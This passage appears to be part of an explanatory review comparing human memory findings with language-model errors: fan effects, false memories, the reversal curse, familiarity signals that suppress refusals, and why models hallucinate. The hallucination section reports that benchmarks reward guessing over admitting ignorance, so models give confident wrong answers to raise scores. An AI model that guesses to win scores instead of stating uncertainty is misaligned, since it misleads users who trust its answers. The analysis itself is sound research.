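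Cao and colleagues tested the effect in GPT-4.1's context window. They invented names for objects and locations, so the model could have no earlier associations with them, and listed 980 pairs in which the items had a fan of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20. The model then judged those pairs and 980 false pairs that recombined the same objects and locations. The researchers repeated this five times with new names. They compared the results with those of two human experiments, by Wickelgren and Corbett (1977) and by Reder and Ross (1983).

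| | Change in fan | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Wickelgren and Corbett | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |
| People, Reder and Ross | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97.0% to 98.8% | 16.9% to 52.5% |

False alarms rose with fan in all three cases, but the ACT-R formula does not fit GPT-4.1's results. Cao and colleagues measured the evidence for each pair as the logarithm of P(old)/P(new), using the model's token probabilities. The formula predicts weaker evidence for true pairs as fan grows, but the average evidence for these pairs rose from about 6.6 to 8.3. For false pairs, it rose from about −4.7 to 0, where the model is equally likely to accept or reject a pair.

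Global matching models, which add up a test item's overlap with everything in memory, fit this pattern better. A test pair whose object and location each appear in 20 listed pairs overlaps a lot with what is in memory, even if the list never puts the two together.

The results at the highest fans call for some caution. According to the main text, each level used 20 objects and 20 locations, which allow 400 combinations. With a fan of 20, the list contains all 400, leaving none for false pairs. With a fan of 12, it contains 240, leaving 160, too few for the 240 false pairs needed. Either some of the "false" pairs were on the list, and GPT-4.1 was right to accept them, or the researchers made them in another way. The figure of 52.5% depends on these highest levels, but the overall effect does not, because false alarms began to rise at a fan of 3, where there were plenty of unused combinations.

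Part of the rise reflects a greater readiness to answer "old". The difference in z-scores between true and false pairs fell only from about 2.8 to 2.2, and it didn't fall at every step. Each conversation included all 1,960 questions, and false alarms climbed from 12.7% among the first 280 to 64.9% among the last 280. Because the order was random, this drift can't explain the effect of fan. But items with a high fan also appeared in more questions, which may have made them even more familiar.

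Associations from training can also affect this kind of judgement. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, gave models a list of half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was present or absent. They measured fan from pretraining by typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. When a bird was missing from the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability if the bird was typical, like a robin, than if it was unusual.

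This is weak evidence of a fan effect in the weights, because the list was in the prompt. The four other models showed no significant effect. There was also no such effect for birds on the list, and in Mistral the pattern for those birds was reversed. The researchers excluded predictions below a probability threshold that they chose after looking at the data. Above all, they measured typicality, rather than the number of facts associated with each bird. A robin resembles the other birds on the list more than a penguin does, so the result may be more like the DRM lure effect than Anderson's fan effect.

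In their second experiment, Roberts and colleagues used 26 facts about people and places, as Anderson had. Both models' confidence that a new combination of person and place was absent from the prompt fell as more facts in the prompt mentioned that person. The effect of places was less consistent, and it was reversed in SOLAR. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be too weak to cause wrong answers.

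Neither group asked models to recall high-fan facts from the weights alone. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts about famous subjects better, even though those subjects probably have more facts attached to them. Interference could still occur in this kind of recall, because facts about famous subjects also appear more often in the training data, which would raise B_i in the formula while the larger fan lowered the other term.

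Finetuning a model on facts about invented people could separate the effect of how often a fact appears from the effect of how many facts the model learns about a person. Every fact would appear equally often, while the number of facts per person ranged from 1 to 20. The researcher would then ask for each fact in a fresh session. If interference occurs in the weights, accuracy should fall as the number of facts per person rises. Wrong answers should also tend to come from the same person's other facts, such as the town where she worked instead of the town where she was born.

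### Errors that drift towards strong associations

In experiments described in his book *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read an unfamiliar folk tale, *The War of the Ghosts*, and reproduce it after various delays. They changed the story to fit what they already knew. The DRM effect is similar, in that people recalling a list of words add one that usually goes with the others.

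*Optimal forgetting*, by Nagy, Török and Orbán, explains both results as a consequence of compression. A memory with limited space can't keep everything, so it should keep what general knowledge can't predict and fill in the rest later. The theory of lossy compression expresses the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

L = D + βR

D is the expected reconstruction error, R is the amount of information stored, and β sets the penalty on storage. As β rises, the system stores less about each item and relies more on its general knowledge, so its reconstructions become more typical.

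Nagy and colleagues trained a neural network on 40-word excerpts from Wikipedia, ignoring word order. The network compressed each DRM list into 100 numbers and generated words from them. Across ten lists, it produced the lure, a related word missing from the list, about as often as the average word on the list. It also reproduced DRM lists more accurately than lists of random words. Its knowledge of which words occur together therefore improved recall overall but also caused it to recall the lure.

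The network learned its associations from its training text. In Wikipedia, *chair* is strongly related to *organization*, presumably because articles mention chairs of committees more often than chairs as furniture. If associations cause the errors, a model's errors should follow the associations in its training data wherever those differ from people's.

The compression account also fits the effect of delay. In an experiment by Toglia and colleagues, people recalled far fewer of the studied words after three weeks, but almost as many of the lures. A memory that gradually loses detail while keeping the theme would behave this way. When Nagy and colleagues increased β in a network for drawings, the network also made more errors that fitted the drawing's category.

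In 2024, Spens and Burgess obtained DRM errors from a similar network trained on simple stories. When their networks reconstructed handwritten digits, two examples of the same digit came out more alike than the originals.

These simulations provide the best argument that human false memories and models' false statements share a cause. Training a language model is also a form of compression. It reduces the sum of −log₂ P over the training text, which is the number of bits a compression program would need to encode that text using the model's predictions. The weights can't hold every detail of the text, so the model has to answer some questions from general patterns, and the most typical answer will sometimes be false.

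The simulations show that compression is enough to produce such errors, but the errors people make may have a different cause, since the activation-monitoring account and fuzzy-trace theory predict many of the same results. The networks are also quite unlike a language model, since they ignore word order and store each list separately from their weights.

In a later experiment, reported in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) finetuned copies of a language model, Mistral 7B. They trained each copy on *The War of the Ghosts* and 1,000 Wikipedia articles about one of five topics: politics, health, the universe, sport or nature. They then gave each copy only the opening words of the story and let it continue, so the rest had to come from the weights.

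The copies added details from their own topics. In the sport version, the men played football and the Egulac side won. In the health version, a doctor bandaged the wounded man and gave him medicine. In the politics version, a court acquitted the men. Across 100 retellings for each topic, the stories moved closer to that topic's articles on a measure of similarity in meaning. The retellings contained more new words at higher temperatures, but some distortion remained when the model always chose the most likely token.

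The researchers chose what each copy learned, so the differences between the retellings must come from that training. This is good evidence that associations in the weights can shape errors about a text the model has learned. It is less clear that they distorted the model's knowledge of the story in particular. Slocum and colleagues found that finetuning on a topic can make the topic come up in unrelated answers, which could also explain the football match. The researchers could test this by having each copy continue a story it was never trained on. If football appeared just as often there, the match in the retelling would reflect a general tendency to bring up sport.

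Spens and Burgess present their system as a model of human memory and explicitly do not claim that language models mirror the brain. That caution matters little for a prediction about errors. If a model gives Pierre Curie's birth year, 1859, as Marie's, the associative account predicts that 1859 appears near her name in the training data more often than other wrong years do. Anyone can check such a prediction on a model with public training data by counting how often each wrong answer appears near the subject and comparing the counts with the model's errors. Wrong answers that are common overall, such as popular years, would need a separate count, because a model might give them for anyone.

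### Familiar names and missing answers

People can judge that they know an answer because the question looks familiar. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed this in 1992 by giving people arithmetic problems and one second to decide whether they would recall the answer or calculate it. When people had practised with the same two numbers but a different operation, they were more likely to choose recall, even though they had never learned the answer to the new problem. Such familiarity can come from many exposures, even if the person remembers none of them.

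*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar signal in two Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. For each pattern, they calculated how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. The best patterns separated the two groups across all four types of name. One was active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another for an invented player called Wilson Brown and the invented title "20 Angry Men". This shows that the signal depends on more than a slight resemblance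 to something famous.

To test whether the "known" and "unknown" patterns affect Gemma 2 2B's behavior, the researchers added them to its activations while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model decline to answer almost every time. Preventing the model from producing that pattern made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The additions were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activations, but the researchers also added random patterns at the same strength for comparison.

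The autoencoder came from a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to chat, so the signal existed before the model learned to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that later training repurposed an existing mechanism.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. This suggests that if a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has stored little else about the person, it may invent a plausible answer.

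The experiments on Gemma don't isolate names that are familiar to the model but about which it knows little. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could answer questions about them, so familiarity and knowledge usually went together. A name that the model had processed thousands of times without learning any of the tested facts would have counted as unknown. Artificially changing the signal shows that it can affect refusals, but doesn't measure how often it causes errors in ordinary use.

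A more recent experiment shows that some models rarely decline to answer because they lack knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions. Of these, 143 were about well-known facts and 153 about obscure ones from before the model's training data ended. The other 488 were about later events. The model declined 147 questions, all about later events, even though it got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, which probably prompted the model to decline.

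Kazei also found a direction in the model's activations that controls how an answer begins. Pushing the activations one way along this direction turned most wrong answers into the opening of a refusal, although only about a third became complete refusals. Pushing them the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged. Kazei found no single pattern for confabulation itself, and suggests that it occurs when the model tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact.

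Qwen therefore answers by default, while Claude 3.5 Haiku declines. A familiar name can make a model answer only if it would otherwise have declined, so the prediction depends on how developers trained the model. We also can't tell from the obscure questions whether familiarity contributed to Qwen's errors. A typical question is who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Its terms are all familiar, as the numbers were in Reder and Ritter's problems, and the set has no comparison group of old facts about unfamiliar names.

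Finetuning could provide that comparison. A researcher would invent three groups of names and finetune a model that normally declines questions about unfamiliar people. The first group would appear often in guest lists and indexes that reveal nothing about the people. The second would appear equally often, in documents that include each person's birthplace, and the third would not appear at all. If the model invented birthplaces for the first group more often than for the third, familiarity alone would have caused the error. The second group would show whether the training was strong enough to teach the model birthplaces that the documents gave.

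## Memory-research predictions that mislead

A well-supported finding about human memory can give the wrong prediction for a language model, and acting on that prediction can lead to serious mistakes. For example, a developer may retrain a model that has lost no stored knowledge, or a lawyer may trust an invented citation because it is so detailed.

### Forgetting over time

In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them later. The saving was 58% after about 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. A memory researcher might therefore expect a model to lose facts as time passes after training.

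Fixed weights don't decay. A model stored on a disk for ten years will give the same probabilities as on the day its developer saved it. It may name a prime minister who has since left office, but that is because the world has changed.

A model loses information when it is trained further, because each update for new text also changes weights that older facts depend on. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other digits. They then trained it only on adding two. After one pass through the new sums, it got many of the old ones wrong.

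*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Zorik Gekhman and colleagues finetuned a model on facts that were new to it. The model's hallucination rate fell at first but later rose. The weights may have lost old facts, but Calderon and colleagues suggest that new knowledge may instead interfere with a model's use of what it learned in pretraining. Running their encoding test before and after finetuning would help to separate the two explanations.

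Psychologists have long disputed whether people forget because time passes or because later experience interferes with older memories. In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach found that two students remembered more syllables after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake. If interference is the main cause, human forgetting is a better guide to models, because it predicts that their losses depend on later learning rather than elapsed time.

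A developer who expects a model's stored facts to fade over time might retrain it every few months to refresh them, but the retraining could itself make the model lose some of those facts. It is safer to test the model on the same questions before and after each round of training, and to avoid changing the weights between rounds.

People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but Cao and colleagues found no such U-shaped pattern in the language models they tested. The models also had less trouble with nonsense words than people do. Both results come from lists in the context window, at the lengths they tried. Other researchers have found that models use the middle of very long prompts less well than the beginning or end, so an important instruction placed there is worth testing at that length.

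### Reversing a fact

People who learn the word pair *horse–lamp* can recall *horse* from *lamp* about as well as *lamp* from *horse*. Michael Kahana set out the evidence in *Associative Symmetry and Memory Theory* (2002). This symmetry suggests that a language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother should also be able to name Cruise as her son.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of reversal with invented celebrities. They finetuned GPT-3 on 30 facts stated description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and 30 others stated name first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all of which kept that fact's order.

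| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to the exact-match scoring, since descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. For the name-first facts, the researchers also gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. They couldn't detect a difference, so the model had not learned even a weak link in the reverse direction. Including other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did a much larger dataset.

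The training objective explains why. A document that says "A is B" adds roughly this to the sum that training reduces:

−log P(A) − log P(B | A)

Neither term contains P(A | B), the probability that the reversed question depends on. In principle it follows from Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

If 30 names are equally likely and only Uriah Hawthorne is paired with *Abyssal Melodies*, Bayes' rule gives his name a probability of 1 given that title. But the network computes this probability from weights that training never adjusted for that purpose, without applying Bayes' rule.

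Other training methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, which was trained to fill in missing passages, compared with 0% for Llama. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports much better reversed answers when models also train on text with the word order reversed but the names intact. Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

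The evidence from real facts is less clear-cut. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private people, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

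Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in newer models. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it could recall 82.9% when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia article and 74% when it reversed that order. Real facts often appear in both orders in the training data, which probably narrows the gap. The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better with the reversed order and the other four did about equally well with both. Thinking before answering also reduced GPT-5's gap, from 9 percentage points to 2.

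Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Their results do show that the fact is in the weights, which is a good reason not to treat every failed reversal as missing knowledge. They don't show that the weights hold a link in each direction, because a multiple-choice question lets the model work forwards from the options. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, the model can check for each band listed whether its first gig was there. Thinking could work the same way, if the model lists likely bands and checks each one.

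A multiple-choice test on the invented celebrities would help settle this, since the finetuned model showed no sign of a reverse link for them. If the model still picked the right name, the forward link would be enough to explain the results of Calderon and colleagues.

Someone who expects a model to recall associations equally well in either direction, as people tend to, can overestimate what it will answer or underestimate what it has stored. A company might finetune a model on sentences such as "Part 7731 is the replacement fuel valve" and assume that mechanics can then ask which part replaces the valve, but the model may fail to answer. The company can avoid this by putting both orders in the training documents or supplying the parts list in the prompt. A privacy auditor might test the link between a person and an address in only one direction, get no answer and wrongly conclude that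 the model hasn't stored the address.

### Detail as a sign of truth

People's memories of real events tend to hold more sensory detail than their memories of imagined ones, but this does not show that a detailed answer from a model is more likely to be true.

Detail is a poor guide to whether a memory is real, even when we are listening to other people. In *Do False Memories Look Real?*, Shaw (2020) showed each participant two videos of the same person. In one, the speaker described a real event from adolescence. The other described an event that an earlier experiment had led the speaker to remember falsely, such as committing an assault or being attacked by an animal.

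| | True accounts that participants believed | False accounts that participants believed |
|---|---|---|
| First study (124 people) | 61% | 43% |
| Second study (82 people) | 63% | 56% |

Participants recognised 57% of the false memories in the first study and 44% in the second, and Shaw's analysis favoured the view that they were guessing. (The abstract gives 61.29% for the first study, but the results section gives that figure for true memories.) Even when Shaw told them that exactly one of the two accounts was false, 65% chose correctly in the first study and 32% in the second. The videos showed eight speakers, whom Shaw had chosen partly because their true and false accounts were similar in length, so less detailed false memories may be easier to spot.

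With a person, at least some of the detail may be left over from the event. A model produces details in the same way as the rest of its answer, by choosing probable tokens. How much the detail should count as evidence depends on the ratio

P(detail | the answer is true) / P(detail | the answer is false)

If a model supplies a title, a university and a year whenever someone asks about a dissertation, whether or not it has the information, the detail is worthless as evidence that it does. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

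| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| The actual dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

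Nothing about the style of the false titles gives them away.

Sewon Min and colleagues measured the accuracy of such details in 2023 with a method called FActScore. They split biographies written by ChatGPT into single statements and found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of them. A fluent, detailed biography can therefore contain many errors, but the result doesn't show whether detailed answers are right less often than plain ones. A researcher could test this by counting the unrequested details in each answer and comparing the counts for right and wrong answers. The test should include questions about invented people, to show how much detail the model produces when it has no information.

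Adding details also creates more chances to be wrong. If each of five details has an independent 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time. A lawyer who takes a volume and page number as a sign that a case exists has misread the evidence, because the numbers are useful only if the lawyer looks them up.

### Guesses that look like distorted memories

A student who falsely remembers seeing *chair* on a word list has distorted the list, and Bartlett's readers distorted a folk tale they had read. Someone used to such errors will expect a language model's false answer to be a distorted version of something in its training data. Some false answers are, but many are only guesses.

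Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model could have given these answers without having been trained on documents that contained the wrong dates.

A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can't work it out from general patterns. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors on such facts follow from how rarely the facts appear. They use Alan Turing's estimate that, in a large sample, the share of observations that occur only once roughly equals the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays are mentioned only once, then about 20% of further questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the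 data. A model that answers those questions anyway will nearly always be wrong.

If s is the share of one-off facts and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. With s = 0.2, the bound is about 19% minus δ for a billion examples and about 8% minus δ for a million. The simple rule that the error rate is at least 20% when 20% of the facts are one-offs therefore needs a very large collection.

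The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact makes no errors, although its δ is then large. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If p is the chance that a guess is right and L is the penalty for an error, the expected score of guessing is

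p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score when p, the chance of being right, is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, so guessing is better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, so abstaining is better.

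| Penalty for an error | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a 30% guess | Expected score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says the evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They reward guessing, and developers optimise for the scores.

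The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes new experiments. Two OpenAI models answered 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows scores with one point deducted for each error.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
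| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −0.55 |

Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini gives more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. The third row is the best evidence that many errors are guesses. Changing the instructions but not the weights raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 21% to 77% and its right answers by only about 6 percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was correct.

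Stating the error penalty in the prompt helps only up to a point. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which instructions to abstain eliminated GPT-4o's false answers, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in 2025 that people would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. His objection is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt the remedy, but it doesn't undermine the diagnosis.

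The theory about rare facts has clearer limits. According to the *Nature* paper, follow-up work by Miao and Kearns largely supports the link between one-off facts and hallucination. But the paper also notes that models have invented a great many references, even though books and articles usually appear many times on web pages and in reference lists. It suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Leading models also fail to recall many facts they have encoded, and gaps in the training data can't explain those failures.

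A developer who treats every wrong birthday a model gives as a distorted memory may waste time searching the training data for a document to delete. That search makes sense when the model gives the same wrong date in nearly every new session. When the date keeps changing, the better remedy is to stop rewarding guesses during training.

### The seahorse emoji

Many people are sure there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. In 2025, users noticed that GPT-5, Claude and other models also said there was one. When people and models make the same unusual mistake, we naturally suspect the same cause.

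duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from Theia Vogel, who investigated the models' behaviour. The models may have learned the belief from text written by people who hold it. Or people and models may have reached it separately, because so many other sea animals have an emoji that a seahorse seems certain to have one too.

A further explanation, by Brian Huang, concerns what happens when a model tries to write the symbol. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces it. Near the end of its computation, the network has a list of numbers h that represents what should come next. It compares h with a similar list u_k for each token k:

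score_k = h · u_k

When a model is about to write a seahorse emoji, h is roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches both, so the highest score goes to something else, such as the emoji for another animal. Once the wrong symbol is in the context window, the model may write a correction that is also wrong. This explains the strange strings of symbols that some models produced, but not why a model writes that the emoji exists, since nothing stops it from writing "no".

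Three tests would help to separate the explanations.

| Test | If the model learned the belief from people's text | If it generalised from other sea animals | If the only problem is writing the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the emoji exists, without asking for the symbol | Says yes | Says yes | Says no |
| Ask about sea animals that have no emoji and that few people misremember | Says no | Says yes | Says no |
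| Train a copy without any text about a seahorse emoji | Says no | Says yes | Says no |

The first two explanations may both be partly right. Removing the text would then make the error less common but not eliminate it. The third test requires training a model from scratch, but a small one with public training data might be enough if it makes the error. The model's age also matters. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), which scores models on this question, began after a post about ChatGPT on 6 September 2025. People have since written many pages explaining that the emoji doesn't exist, so a newer model may answer correctly because it learned from them. Its correct answer wouldn't show why the older models were wrong.

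Someone who half remembers the emoji might ask a chatbot whether it existed and take a yes as independent confirmation. If the model learned the claim from people with the same false memory, its answer adds no evidence. Psychologists who use models as stand-ins for human subjects face a similar risk, because a model can match people's errors just by learning what people say.
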